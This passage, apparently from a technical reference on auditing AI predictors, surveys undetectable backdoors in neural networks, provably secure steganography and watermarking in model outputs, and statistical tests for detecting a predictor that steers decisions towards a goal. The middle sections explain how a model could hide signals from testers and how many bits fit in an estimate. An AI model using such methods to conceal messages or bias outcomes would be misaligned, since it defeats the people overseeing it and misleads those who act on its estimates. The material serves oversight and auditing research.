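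Like the signature backdoor, this one has no effect until someone uses the key. Even then, the key holder can only make the model repeat an answer, not choose a new one. Bogdanov and colleagues leave open whether a trainer could gain stronger control in a similar way. On ordinary inputs, planting the key changes the average of any score between 0 and 1 by at most the bound on detection, which is 0.017 in the example. The argument that clean models have the same hidden feature would not apply to a predictor that regularly underestimated the repair risk of one contractor's bridges, unless the clean models also favoured that contractor.

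### What the clothing images demonstrate

Bogdanov and colleagues tried their backdoor on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten categories. They trained a network to turn each picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar pictures close together. The network's first layer was a frozen matrix that compressed 784 pixel values into 256 numbers. A simple classifier using the embeddings labelled about 89 per cent of the test pictures correctly, compared with at most 84 per cent for purely linear models, so the network could still learn under the three conditions.

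They added a scaled-up version of z to a picture of an ankle boot to make the change visible. They first had to make all the pictures greyer so that no pixel would go beyond pure black or white, which lowered accuracy to about 86.5 per cent. The altered boot looked clearly different from the original, but the network mapped the two much closer together than two ordinary pictures of ankle boots. With some settings, the gap between colliding pictures was orders of magnitude smaller.

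The experiment shows that the key works in a trained network, but provides almost no evidence that the backdoor is hard to detect. The layer compresses its input only about threefold, so the bound √(m/n) is 0.57, which excludes very little. A tester could get an advantage of about 0.16 by adding up the squared weights. The theorem's lower limit on strength is also below 1 at this size, so it does not guarantee the key holder any advantage. Bogdanov and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept and leave a precise estimate of the statistical distance to future work.

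A separate experiment tested how hard it is to match the key, using single layers that compress 100 numbers. With 10 outputs, the planted list gave an Az of length 1.6 × 10^−10, while the best of three other search methods reached 0.03. With 30 outputs, the lengths were 3.3 × 10^−10 and 0.13. A standard statistical check found nothing unusual in the individual rows of a planted matrix.

However, these planted lists are far more extreme than anything an honest matrix of that size would contain, so a tester with unlimited time could find one by trying every possibility and know that somebody had planted it. A well-known efficient algorithm for finding short lattice vectors is also guaranteed to recover the key if the trainer shrinks Az so far that the planted list stands out enough from all the others. In tests with up to 50 inputs, the algorithm failed as long as the trainer did not shrink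 Az too far. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that no efficient test can detect the stronger backdoors in their experiments, but they have not proved it.

### Networks that nobody can read

Kalavasis and colleagues can start from almost any kind of trained network, without a random layer. The trainer converts the network into a logic circuit, adds a backdoor, obfuscates the circuit and converts it back into a network. The backdoor activates only if the least significant digits of the input contain a valid signature and a secret seed. To check the seed, the circuit uses a pseudorandom generator to expand it into a string twice as long, then compares the result with a stored string. If the stored string were truly random, almost certainly no seed would match it, so the backdoor could never activate and the circuit would compute exactly what the honest one does. Indistinguishability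 obfuscation, the method they use, guarantees that no efficient test can distinguish the obfuscated versions of two circuits with the same size and function. An efficient test also can't distinguish a truly random string from one the generator produced, so it can't distinguish the obfuscated circuit with a working backdoor from an obfuscated honest one. The signature makes the backdoor non-replicable, which is an advantage over the random-feature versions.

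The clean reference is unusual because it contains only obfuscated models. Kalavasis and colleagues argue that companies have good reasons to obfuscate their networks, such as to protect trade secrets and private training data. But Bogdanov and colleagues point out that this kind of obfuscation is still far too inefficient to use in practice, and Kalavasis and colleagues call their own constructions purely theoretical. A bank that received such a network today would see immediately that it was not ordinary, and could refuse it without knowing whether it had a backdoor. If companies routinely obfuscated their models, the bank would lose that option, and reading the weights would not help it find a backdoor of this kind, though it could still compare the model's answers with actual outcomes.

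## Proofs that outputs can carry a hidden signal

A backdoor does nothing until somebody gives the model a special input, but a model can also hide a secret in its answers for somebody with the right key to read. Hiding messages in innocent-looking material is called steganography, and Gustavus Simmons gave the problem its standard form in 1983. In his version, two prisoners want to plan an escape, but a warden reads all their letters. Encryption alone won't help, because the warden will punish them for anything that looks like code, so they need to hide the plan in letters that look ordinary.

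For a predictor, the letters are the probabilities it returns, the warden is anyone who tests them, and the other prisoner is a person or program with the key. A steganographic signal is a message hidden in ordinary-looking output. Kalavasis and colleagues use steganography in a language-model version of their backdoor because a written prompt has no least significant digits in which to hide a trigger.

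### Measuring how much a message shows

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, extended a definition he had first published in 1998. He treated the warden's job as a choice between two explanations for the same letter. Let P(x) be the probability that an honest sender produces output x, and Q(x) the probability that a sender with a hidden message produces it. The relative entropy, or divergence, between the two is

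D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x) / Q(x))

where the sum covers every possible output. This is the average weight of evidence that one honest output provides for the sender's innocence. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Cachin calls a scheme ε-secure if the divergence D is at most ε, and perfectly secure if D is zero, which happens only when the two distributions are identical. The divergence limits how well any tester can detect hidden messages, whatever their computing power. For example, a tester who never accuses an honest sender must miss at least a fraction e^−D of the hidden messages, which is 99 per cent when D is 0.01.

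The definition is useful only if it assumes a realistic account of what honest senders do. A message encrypted with a one-time pad looks exactly like a string of random digits, so it would be perfectly secure between prisoners who normally sent each other random digits, but Cachin points out that no warden would allow them to.

### Choosing between honest drafts

Hopper, Langford and von Ahn (2002), in *Provably Secure Steganography*, proved that one-way functions are enough to hide messages from every efficient tester. The journal version of *Provably Secure Steganography*, from 2009, gives a very simple method for sending one bit. The sender and receiver share the key to a pseudorandom function that labels every possible output 0 or 1. The sender then does the following:

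1. Draw an output in the honest way.
2. If its label matches the secret bit, send it.
3. If not, draw another honest output and send that one, whatever its label.

Suppose the labels are truly random and an honest sender produces output d with probability P(d). A sender hiding a signal can send d in two ways. The sender may draw d first and find that its label matches, which has probability P(d)/2. Or the sender may reject the first draft, which happens half the time, and then draw d. Together, those two events also have probability P(d)/2. The total is P(d), the same as for an honest sender.

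The receiver finds the right label with probability ½ + ¼ × the chance that two honest drafts differ, which is about three-quarters when drafts almost never coincide. In that case, if the sender repeats the bit over 100 outputs, a majority vote fails fewer than four times in a million. A running counter gives each output fresh labels, so the sender doesn't keep favouring the same words.

The actual labels come from a pseudorandom function, which no efficient tester without the key can distinguish from a truly random one. The proof holds even if the tester knows the method, samples honest outputs and chooses the hidden messages. Hopper and colleagues also proved that this kind of steganography requires one-way functions.

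The method is slow, because hiding ten bits at once takes ten-bit labels and about a thousand drafts before one matches. Forty bits would take about a trillion. Hopper and colleagues show that no method can do much better if it works for every source and can only draw samples, because a sender who makes t drafts can hide only about log₂ t bits. Their proof uses a source whose honest outputs are random points on a secret curve. A sender who has seen too few points to work out the curve can't invent a new point on it, and a tester who collects enough points can spot any fake, so the sender has to choose among the drafts already made.

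Hopper and colleagues stress that their proof depends on a perfect supply of honest drafts, each independent of the others. A person asked to write the same letter again would remember the first attempt, so the second draft would not be independent. Language models come much closer to meeting this requirement, because anyone who runs one can sample again from the same prompt.

### Using all the freedom in an output

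A language model also gives its operator the exact probability of every next word, so the sender doesn't need trial and error. Suppose the model would normally write "likely" half the time, and "probable" and "possible" a quarter of the time each. The sender takes the next two bits of a secret message and writes "likely" for 00 or 01, "probable" for 10 and "possible" for 11. If the four pairs of bits are equally common, all three words appear at exactly their normal rates.

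Mathematicians call such an arrangement a coupling, a joint distribution of messages and outputs in which each keeps its own distribution. Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues (2022), in *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling*, proved that a scheme is perfectly secure if and only if it comes from a coupling. They also worked out which coupling carries the most. The information that reaches the receiver is

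I(X;S) = H(X) + H(S) − H(X,S)

where X is the message, S is the output and H is entropy, the average number of random bits needed to produce something. Perfect security fixes H(X) and H(S), so the sender does best by making the joint entropy H(X,S) as small as possible. In the example, the message has two bits of entropy, the word has 1.5 and the pair has two, so 1.5 bits get through. If the sender had picked the word without looking at the message, the pair would have 3.5 bits of entropy and nothing would get through.

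That example hides as much as the word's entropy allows. *Capacity of Steganographic Channels* (2008) shows that a perfectly secure scheme, under Cachin's definition, can hide at most the entropy of the source in each output. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) describes a scheme that approaches this limit as the blocks of output grow longer, for sources with limited memory. *Shifting-Merging* (2025) reports that another method, called distribution copies, can reach only the minimum entropy, which depends on the single most probable output and would be one bit in the example.

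Finding the best coupling is computationally hard in general, as *Efficient ε-approximate minimum-entropy couplings* (2025) explains, but fast approximations come within one bit of the smallest joint entropy and still preserve the honest distribution exactly. *Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling* (2025) points out that the sender may repeatedly lose up to a bit. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) adds that the receiver makes some errors and that the calculation is too slow for a full vocabulary. These drawbacks affect speed and capacity but don't make the signal easier to detect.

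Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested their method on GPT-2, an early language model, and on models that generate speech and images. The measured divergence was no larger than the computer's rounding errors, while that of three earlier methods was many orders of magnitude larger. The speech model had only 0.35 bits of entropy per step, but at 24,000 steps a second it could carry up to 8,400 hidden bits every second.

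Coupling assumes that all messages are equally likely, but real messages are not. The sender can fix this by flipping the message bits selected by a random key that both sides share. Security stays perfect only if the key is as long as the message and the sender never reuses it. A short key stretched by a pseudorandom function is enough for most purposes, but the guarantee then holds only against efficient testers. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* notes that hiding a message requires no key if the message already looks like random noise.

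*Public-Key Steganography* gives methods for sending a hidden message to someone who has shared no secret with the sender. The message stays hidden only from efficient testers, and the paper explains that no such method could hide it from a tester with unlimited computing power.

### Watermarks that leave the text unchanged

To undo a coupling, a receiver generally needs the model's probabilities, and so has to know the prompt. *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) removed this requirement for a signal that only shows that a particular model wrote a text.

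The watermarking scheme first turns each word or word fragment into binary digits. Without the watermark, the model would write 1 for digit j with some probability p_j. The watermarked model instead writes 1 if a secret number u_j, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, is at most p_j. This happens with probability exactly p_j, so a single response looks no different from an unwatermarked one to anyone who lacks the secret numbers.

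Somebody who has them gives each digit a score of ln(1/u_j) if it is 1 and ln(1/(1 − u_j)) if it is 0. In text that has nothing to do with the secret numbers, the average score is 1. In watermarked text, the model writes 1 only when u_j is small enough, which raises the average to

1 + ln 2 × H(p_j)

A digit that was equally likely to be 0 or 1 scores 1.69 on average. The average falls to 1.06 for a digit to which the model gave a 99 per cent probability, and to 1, the same as for ordinary text, when that probability was 100 per cent.

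The reader adds up the scores. Over 10,000 digits of ordinary text, the total is about 10,000, with a standard deviation of 100. Raising the total by a convincing 500 requires about 720 bits of entropy in the text, or 0.07 bits per digit. The formal theorem is stricter and requires entropy proportional to λ√L, where λ is the key length and L is the text length.

If the model reused the same secret numbers for every response, a tester could ask one question twice and get the same answer. Christ and colleagues therefore have the model write the opening of each response with real randomness, until it has used λ bits of entropy. A pseudorandom function then turns the key and the opening into the secret numbers for the rest of the response. Openings almost never repeat, so neither do these numbers. The reader, who has the key, finds the signal by trying every possible opening. No efficient tester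 can tell the marked model from the original, however many questions it has time to ask. Like the proof for the signature backdoor, this one assumes only that one-way functions exist.

The watermark conveys only that this model wrote the text. Christ and colleagues prove that anyone with a fairly strong form of access to the model can remove any undetectable watermark, using a number of queries proportional to the length of the text.

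Schroeder de Witt and colleagues likewise assume that the output reaches the receiver unaltered, and they leave noisy channels to future work. Hopper and colleagues construct messages that survive tampering up to a limit, which depends on how much information about the original output remains after the tampering. A paraphrase that kept the facts but chose all the wording independently of the original would erase any signal hidden in the wording. Ordinary paraphrasing is less thorough, so how much of the signal survives depends on what the paraphrase leaves unchanged.

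### How many bits fit in a probability

All these methods work only if the output can vary. If a predictor must return one exact number, two honest drafts would never differ, the entropy would be zero, and the watermark's score would stay at 1.

A predictor can carry a signal in the error that its users tolerate. Suppose users accept any estimate within 0.01 of the right answer, and the predictor reports four decimal places. If the right answer is 0.3000, the predictor can return any of about 200 values from 0.2900 to 0.3100. Since log₂ 200 is about 7.6, each answer can hold about 7.6 bits. Thirty-four answers could hold a 256-bit key, and a thousand could hold about 950 characters of plain text.

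The figure of 7.6 bits assumes that the errors of honest models are spread evenly over the whole range. If the errors follow a narrow bell curve instead, the signal has to follow the same curve to stay hidden, and a standard deviation of 0.001 leaves room for about 5.4 bits. A model couldn't hide any signal from a tester who could calculate the right answer and knew that honest models return it exactly. Scientist AI's testers can't check each answer this way, because they usually can't compute the Bayesian posterior.

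Rounding to two decimals removes about four-fifths of the capacity for a hidden signal. The only possible answers are then 0.29, 0.30 and 0.31. If the original 200 values were equally common, these would come up about 25, 50 and 25 per cent of the time, which leaves 1.5 bits. The rounding moves each estimate by at most 0.005, less than the error users already accept. Rounding to the nearest 0.05 would leave only 0.30 and no capacity, but an estimate near a boundary, such as 0.325, could still round up or down and carry one bit.

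### A signal needs a reader

A hidden signal changes outcomes only if something decodes it. Suppose a predictor encodes "hire this contractor" across a thousand estimates of bridge repairs. Under perfect security, the estimates have the same distribution as those from a model with no hidden message. If nobody has the key, the city's hiring decisions also follow the same distribution, so the contractor is no more likely to be hired.

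The reader might be an employee with the key or another AI system that acts on what it decodes. It might also be a model trained on the predictor's answers, since experiments on "subliminal learning" suggest that a model can pick up a trait from data that seems unrelated to that trait. In each case, the signal affects the world only by changing what the reader does. The capacity of 7.6 bits per answer therefore limits how much the predictor can communicate to such a reader. It does not measure how far the predictor can steer people who simply use its estimates.

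### How small differences add up over many outputs

Perfect security is hard to achieve outside theory, and a scheme that merely comes close may not stay hidden. When outputs are independent, their divergences add up, so n outputs provide n times as much evidence as one. Take a divergence of 10^−6 nats per output. This is what a tester would get from a yes-or-no choice that an honest model makes evenly and the suspect model makes 50.07 per cent one way. One answer reveals almost nothing, but the best possible test improves steadily if the difference consists of many small, independent pieces of evidence:

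| Outputs | Total divergence (nats) | Largest possible advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.52 |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | 0.97 |

The figures describe an ideal tester who knows both distributions exactly and has unlimited computing power, so a real tester would probably need more outputs. But with enough outputs, the ideal tester can detect any fixed divergence, however small, with near-certainty, and a widely used predictor might return a million answers in a day. Cachin uses Stein's lemma to show that, for a given rate of false alarms, the best test's chance of missing the signal falls exponentially with the number of outputs.

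Cachin's definition uses the total divergence divided by the number of outputs, so over a long stream a scheme can remain ε-secure while a tester becomes almost certain of the signal. To stay hidden permanently from a tester with unlimited computing power, the sender has to keep the total small, so the divergence per output must be zero or shrink quickly enough as the outputs accumulate. Rounding errors of around 10^−16 nats per output aren't strictly zero, but they would take about 10^16 outputs to add up to one nat.

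Schemes with a short key stay hidden only as long as their pseudorandom function remains secure. While it does, an efficient tester's advantage is negligible over any number of outputs that the tester could feasibly collect. If somebody breaks the function, even thirty years later, they can test all of the predictor's past outputs, which remain on file.

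## Why steering towards a known outcome leaves a statistical trace

A predictor that steers has to influence people who hold no key, ask ordinary questions and act on the answers, whereas a backdoor or hidden signal needs somebody to trigger or read it. The predictor's estimates must therefore be wrong in a direction that favours some outcome. Anyone can detect errors with a consistent direction by comparing enough estimates with what happened.

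### The steering identity

The derivation that follows is this reference's own, although it needs only elementary probability. Let the goal be the outcome that a predictor might steer towards, such as one contractor winning more of a city's bridge work. For a question x, such as whether a certain bridge will need major repairs within five years, define:

- p(x), the true probability that the answer is yes
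- q(x) = p(x) + b(x), the predictor's estimate, so that b(x) is its error
- Y, which is 1 if the answer turns out to be yes and 0 if it turns out to be no
- g(x), a number from −1 to 1 that measures how much raising the estimate favours the goal

A higher risk estimate for one of the contractor's own bridges hurts its chances, so g is −1 for those bridges. For simplicity, let g be 0 for everybody else's. Steering is the average of the error times g, over all the questions people ask:

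S = E[b(x)·g(x)]

If the contractor built a fifth of the bridges and the predictor underestimates the risk of each of those by 0.05, then S = 0.2 × (−0.05) × (−1) = 0.01. When people respond in proportion to the estimates, S is proportional to the change in how often the goal comes about. Otherwise, this relationship is an approximation that works best for small errors.

The residual is Y − q(x), the outcome minus the estimate. Multiply it by g and take the average:

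E[(Y − q)·g] = E[(p − q)·g] = −E[b·g] = −S

The first step replaces Y with p because, among questions like x, the answer is yes with probability p(x). This assumes the estimate doesn't change the answer. The second step uses the definition of b.

In the example, the contractor's bridges need repairs five percentage points more often than predicted, so their residuals average 0.05. Multiplying this average by g and by the bridges' one-fifth share gives −0.01.

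S is the quantity that somebody trying to steer would want to increase, and an auditor can estimate it from a record of questions, estimates and outcomes. The auditor doesn't need the true probabilities, the weights or a secret key. Honestly trained models aren't needed for comparison either, because the actual outcomes serve as the reference. A predictor could bring the average residual back to zero by overestimating the risk of some of the contractor's other bridges, but S would then be zero too, and the contractor would lose its advantage.

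Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Calibrated Multiaccuracy*, define a predictor's multiaccuracy error as the largest absolute value of the average E[g·(Y − q)] over a chosen class of functions g. By the identity, this error is the most the predictor steers towards or away from any goal in the class.

### Errors in a pseudorandom pattern

Suppose a predictor adds 0.05 to some estimates and subtracts 0.05 from others, and a pseudorandom function with a secret key chooses the sign for each question. The error is b(x) = δF(x), where δ is 0.05 and F(x) is +1 or −1. (The true probabilities must lie between 0.05 and 0.95 so that the estimates stay between 0 and 1.)

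The cost in accuracy follows from a standard formula, which Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, use to divide squared error into two parts:

E[(Y − q)²] = E[(q − p)²] + E[(Y − p)²]

The first part is δ², or 0.0025. The second part comes from the unpredictability of the outcomes, which no predictor can remove. If every question were an even chance, the squared error would rise from 0.25 to 0.2525. An auditor who saw only the total would not know the cause because, as Gopalan and Hu point out, a large squared error can come from real randomness or from patterns too complex for the model to learn. Even an auditor who knew every true probability would see signs that looked like coin tosses.

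However, these errors don't steer. If the signs really were coin tosses, the errors that favour the goal would nearly cancel those that work against it. With N equally common questions, S would typically be no larger than δ/√N, which is 0.00005 for a million questions and about 3 × 10^−21 for 2^128 questions.

Replacing the coin tosses with a pseudorandom function makes no noticeable difference for any goal that a tester can compute efficiently without the key. If it made a noticeable difference, the tester could evaluate the function on random questions, multiply each result by g and average the products. An average clearly different from zero would distinguish the function from a truly random one, which no efficient test can do.

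This argument requires a wide spread of questions and a goal fixed independently of the key. If people asked only a hundred different questions, chance alone could produce an S of about 0.005. When both conditions hold, a city that used this predictor would repair some bridges too early and others too late, but the mistakes would help the contractor about as often as they hurt it.

### Steering on a secret tenth of questions

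To favour the contractor, the errors have to follow g. A predictor could do this and still keep secret which questions it distorts. Suppose that g is +1 or −1 on every question and that a pseudorandom function selects a tenth of them. On those questions, the predictor shifts its estimate by 0.1 in the direction that favours the goal. Then

S = 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

A predictor that shifted every estimate by 0.01 towards the goal would have the same S. An auditor who multiplies the residuals by g and averages them should get about −0.01 from either predictor. The secret selection makes the residuals slightly more variable, so when the outcomes are close to even chances, the auditor needs about 0.4 per cent more data than for the uniform shift. An auditor with the key could examine only the distorted questions and would need roughly a tenth as much data, but the steering can be found without the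 key.

The predictor also can't concentrate the steering in arbitrarily few questions, because no estimate can move by more than 1. An S of 0.01 therefore requires distorting at least 1 per cent of questions. A dormant trigger passes this test only because it affects almost no ordinary questions, which also means it produces almost no steering.

Squared error is a poor guide to steering. It rises most for the distortion that doesn't steer at all, and it differs tenfold between the two that steer equally:

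| Distortion | Rise in squared error | Steering S |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 up or down in a pseudorandom pattern | 0.0025 | negligible |
| 0.1 towards the goal on a secret tenth | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 towards the goal on every question | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

A low squared error limits steering, because S can't exceed the square root of E[b²]. A predictor whose squared error is within 0.0001 of the best possible can therefore steer by at most 0.01. Developers rarely know the best possible squared error, because it depends on how unpredictable the outcomes are, but an auditor who measures S directly doesn't need to know it.

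### How many outcomes the auditor needs

In practice, an auditor has to estimate S from a limited number of labelled cases, which are questions whose answers have come in. If the cases are independent and represent the questions people ask, the number required is about

n = ((z₁ + z₂)·σ / S)²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the product of the residual and g, z₁ sets the rate of false alarms, and z₂ sets the chance of detecting steering. For a one-sided test with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and a 90 per cent chance of detection, z₁ is 1.645 and z₂ is 1.282. With σ = 0.5 and S = 0.01, the auditor needs about 21,400 labelled cases.

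The standard deviation, σ, is typically 0.5 for questions with even chances. For events that happen 5 per cent of the time, σ is about 0.22, and about 4,100 cases are enough. In the bridge example, only the contractor's own bridges provide evidence, and the auditor needs at most about 860 of them to detect an error of 0.05.

The auditor may not know which contractor, if any, the predictor favours. Testing many goals increases the risk of a false alarm. The simplest remedy is a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate of 5 per cent by the number of goals. For a million goals, each test may raise a false alarm only once in 20 million tries. That raises z₁ to 5.33 and the number of cases needed to about 109,000. The auditor can use the same cases for every goal, so checking a million goals takes about five times as much data as checking one.

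| Steering S | Cases for one goal | Cases for a million goals | Cases for a trillion goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 860 | 4,400 | 7,600 |
| 0.01 | 21,400 | 109,000 | 190,000 |
| 0.001 | 2.1 million | 10.9 million | 19 million |

Weaker steering is much harder to detect, because detecting an S one-tenth as large takes a hundred times as many cases, but it also achieves less. With a million labelled cases and one suspected goal, the auditor has a 90 per cent chance of detecting an S of about 0.0015, which would change roughly 1,500 of the million decisions if people responded to estimates one for one. With a hundred million cases, the auditor has the same chance of detecting an S of about 0.00015, which would change about 15,000 of the hundred million decisions, a tenth of the previous share.

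Steering at any fixed rate eventually becomes detectable as labelled cases accumulate. A longer key can make a backdoor much harder to find, but it doesn't help hide steering, because the auditor doesn't need to look for a key.

### Why ordinary calibration is not enough

Forecasters often check whether a predictor is calibrated, meaning that about 30 per cent of the events it rates at 0.3 happen, and likewise for every other value. Gopalan and Hu show that the most common measure of calibration error equals the largest value of E[h(q)·(Y − q)] over all functions h of the estimate q that stay between −1 and 1. By the steering identity, a perfectly calibrated predictor can't steer towards a goal if g depends only on the number it reports. This doesn't rule out steering in the bridge example, where g depends on who built the bridge.

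Suppose half the contractor's designs have a repair risk of 0.1 and half have a risk of 0.5, and the city approves any design with an estimated risk of 0.3 or less. With accurate estimates, the city would approve half the designs. A predictor that returned 0.3 for every design would be perfectly calibrated, since 0.3 is the average risk, and the city would approve them all. An auditor could detect this by checking the riskier designs separately, where repairs would be 20 percentage points more common than predicted.

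*Persuasive Calibration* (Feng and Tang, 2025) studies this kind of manipulation in general. In its model, a designer builds a predictor for a person who takes its estimates at face value, and the designer may want that person to make different choices. The designer's only constraint is a limit on calibration error. When the limit is zero, the problem becomes Bayesian persuasion, a standard economic model of how to influence a decision by choosing what information to reveal. The designer can therefore steer decisions even with a perfectly calibrated predictor. The paper also gives a polynomial-time method for computing the designer's best predictor under the most common measure of calibration error.

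### Multicalibration

Researchers who study algorithmic fairness have worked on the related problem of protecting many groups from biased estimates without listing them all by hand. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, start with a basic requirement called accuracy in expectation. For a group of cases, the average estimate must be within α of the average true probability:

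|E[q(x) − p(x)]| ≤ α, averaged over the group

Multiaccuracy requires this for every group in a collection C. Each group's requirement corresponds to setting g in the steering identity to 1 inside the group and 0 outside. For a group that makes up a fifth of all cases, an α of 0.05 limits S to 0.01.

Multiaccuracy still permits some bad predictors. If every bridge in a group has a risk of 0.5, a predictor could assign 0 to half of them and 1 to the other half and still have the right average. Multicalibration rules this out by requiring calibration within every group, so about 30 per cent of the contractor's bridges with an estimate of 0.3 must need repairs. The formal definition allows exceptions for a small fraction of each group.

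The collection C can be very large, and its groups can overlap. It might contain every group defined by combining four facts about a bridge, or every group that a program of limited size could pick out. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues explain this choice by describing an auditor who waits for the outcomes and then finds a group that did better than predicted. The predictor may have missed something about the group, or its members may just have been lucky. They conclude that a predictor should be judged on groups that somebody could have identified efficiently from the data beforehand. They exclude arbitrary random groups, which could each take about as many bits to describe as there are individuals.

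Their method for achieving multiaccuracy is simple:

1. Start with an estimate of 0.5 for everyone.
2. Look for a group in C whose average estimate differs too much from its average outcome.
3. Move all the estimates in that group by the difference, keeping them between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat until no such group remains.

Each correction reduces the squared distance between the estimates and the true probabilities. That distance starts at a bounded value and can't fall below zero, so the process has to stop. If the smallest group contains a share γ of the population, the process needs at most on the order of 1/(α²γ) corrections. Their method for multicalibration is similar but also has to check the groups formed by its own changing estimates. It loses almost no accuracy, because any large change it makes to a predictor brings the estimates closer to the true probabilities.

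The number of labelled cases they require grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, as in the Bonferroni calculation, but the computing time can grow much faster. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that multicalibration is about as hard as weak agnostic learning, the task of finding a rule that fits some data slightly better than chance, even if no rule fits them well. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the worst-case time must grow as some power of the number of groups.

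With the pseudorandom errors, an auditor can have enough data to identify the goal but no feasible way to find it. Each possible key defines a goal that matches its pattern of signs, and the steering towards the real key's goal is 0.05. If the key has 128 bits, about 21,000 labelled cases are enough to identify that goal among all 2^128 candidates, according to the Bonferroni calculation. But nobody could test every candidate, and if the function is secure, there is no efficient shortcut. For an ordinary goal, such as favouring a named contractor, the auditor can test each contractor on the list.

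### Outcome indistinguishability

Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, express a similar guarantee in cryptographic terms. Imagine two sets of records. The first contains real cases and their real outcomes. The second contains the same kinds of cases, but a computer has invented each outcome by tossing a biased coin that comes up yes with probability q(x). A predictor is outcome indistinguishable for a class of tests if no test in the class has an advantage of more than ε in telling the two apart:

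|Pr[test returns 1 on a real record] − Pr[test returns 1 on an invented record]| ≤ ε

Here, the tester tries to distinguish the predictor's version of the world from the world itself, rather than a biased model from a clean one as in the backdoor proofs.

In the bridge example, suppose a test returns 1 if the contractor built the bridge and it needed major repairs. The contractor built a fifth of all the bridges. If their average risk is 0.30 and the predictor's estimates for them average 0.25, the test returns 1 on 6 per cent of the real records and 5 per cent of the invented ones. Its advantage is 0.01, which equals S. For any other goal, a similar test that can also use randomness has an advantage equal to the size of S. An outcome-indistinguishable predictor therefore can't steer by more than ε towards any goal whose corresponding test is in the class.

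Dwork and colleagues distinguish four levels of access, using the example of a medical board that audits predictions of whether patients will survive for five years:

- The board sees only the patients' files and outcomes. Passing these tests is equivalent to multiaccuracy, with suitably matched tests and groups.
- The board also sees the estimate for each patient. Passing is then equivalent to multicalibration in the same sense.
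- The board can ask for estimates for any other patients, including invented ones.
- The board can read the predictor's full code.

At the first two levels, some predictor always passes, and its size grows only in proportion to the size of the tests and to 1/ε². The third level is much harder to pass because the auditor can choose questions after seeing the case. For example, an auditor might take a real bridge, change only the builder's name, and use the resulting change in the estimate to decide how to weight that bridge's residual. If certain well-studied problems are as hard as they seem, there are situations in which no efficient predictor can pass even quite simple tests of this kind. Dwork and colleagues use this result to argue that auditors should have at least this kind of access, because historical predictions alone don't support such strong tests.

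Individual estimates can be wrong even when the guarantee holds. Suppose half of all patients are certain to survive and half are certain to die, but no efficient method can tell which are which. A predictor that gives everyone 0.5 passes every efficient test that uses only the files and outcomes, though each estimate is wrong by 0.5. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that their methods can therefore produce an incorrect model whose flaws no efficient inspection would reveal. Like the pseudorandom errors, these mistakes may be large, but they don't favour any goal that an efficient test can compute.

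### What stronger guarantees cost

Two papers from 2026 calculate how many labelled cases a developer needs to train a predictor with such guarantees. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) shows that when the number of groups can grow as ε shrinks, multicalibration with error ε takes about ε^−3 cases, compared with about ε^−2 for ordinary calibration. For an ε of 0.01, that means about a million cases instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

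Lu and colleagues study calibrated multiaccuracy, a less demanding combination that requires ordinary calibration over the whole population and accurate averages for every test in the class. It covers steering goals for which g depends only on the estimate or is one of the listed functions of the question. They prove that if the class of tests isn't too large, a predictor that may use random numbers needs about ε^−5/2 cases, or roughly 100,000 for an ε of 0.01. A predictor that must always give the same answer to the same question needs about ε^−8/3, or roughly 215,000.

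Random rounding partly explains this difference. To round 0.324 to a multiple of 0.05, a predictor can return 0.30 with probability 0.52 and 0.35 with probability 0.48. The average is still 0.324, so the rounding doesn't change S for any goal that depends only on the question. Always rounding to the nearest multiple could shift many estimates in the same direction.

*Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (2026) proves that loss outcome indistinguishability, whose tests are based on the losses people would suffer when acting on the estimates, implies calibrated multiaccuracy. Earlier work had proved the converse, so the two are equivalent in power. This suggests that calibrated multiaccuracy, which is easier to achieve, covers much of what people need when they make decisions with a predictor.

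An auditor who only wants to check a finished predictor for steering doesn't have these extra requirements. The number of cases the auditor needs grows as 1/S² and with the logarithm of the number of goals, as in the earlier table.

### A bias towards a goal is not proof of an aim

A value of S clearly different from zero shows that the predictor's errors favour a goal, but not that anybody, or any process inside the model, aimed at it.

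Perhaps the contractor builds mostly steel bridges, and the training data contain few of them. A predictor trained mainly on concrete bridges might underestimate the risk for steel ones and so favour the contractor without using its name. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe a similar case in lending. An algorithm designed to maximise a bank's returns concentrates on the groups that offer the largest gains, and assigns everyone in a poorer community the same low chance of repaying. Qualified borrowers in that community lose out, although nobody designed the algorithm to exclude them.

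Even a pattern that matches an optimal strategy may have an innocent explanation. Feng and Tang show that, in one common setting, a designer allowed a small calibration error should make high estimates too high and low estimates too low, and leave those in the middle accurate. They note that other researchers have found similar errors in ordinary neural networks, which nobody had trained to persuade anyone.

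Some goal will always appear to benefit from a predictor's errors. If g is +1 wherever the estimate is too high and −1 wherever it is too low, S equals the average size of the errors. A Bonferroni correction doesn't help, because it only guards against flukes in the sample, and these biases are real. Suppose honest training produces errors that vary between contractors with a standard deviation of 0.02. Among a hundred contractors, the most favoured would typically gain about 0.05. With enough data, an auditor would reliably detect that bias, and the contractor might look guilty.

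To judge whether the bias is suspicious, the auditor has to know how large such biases usually are among honestly trained models. The auditor can measure steering without a clean reference, but a reference is important for explaining it. If twenty honest models trained on the same data favoured the same contractor by similar amounts, the data would be the most likely cause. If only one supplier's model favoured that contractor, the auditor would have good reason to investigate the supplier.

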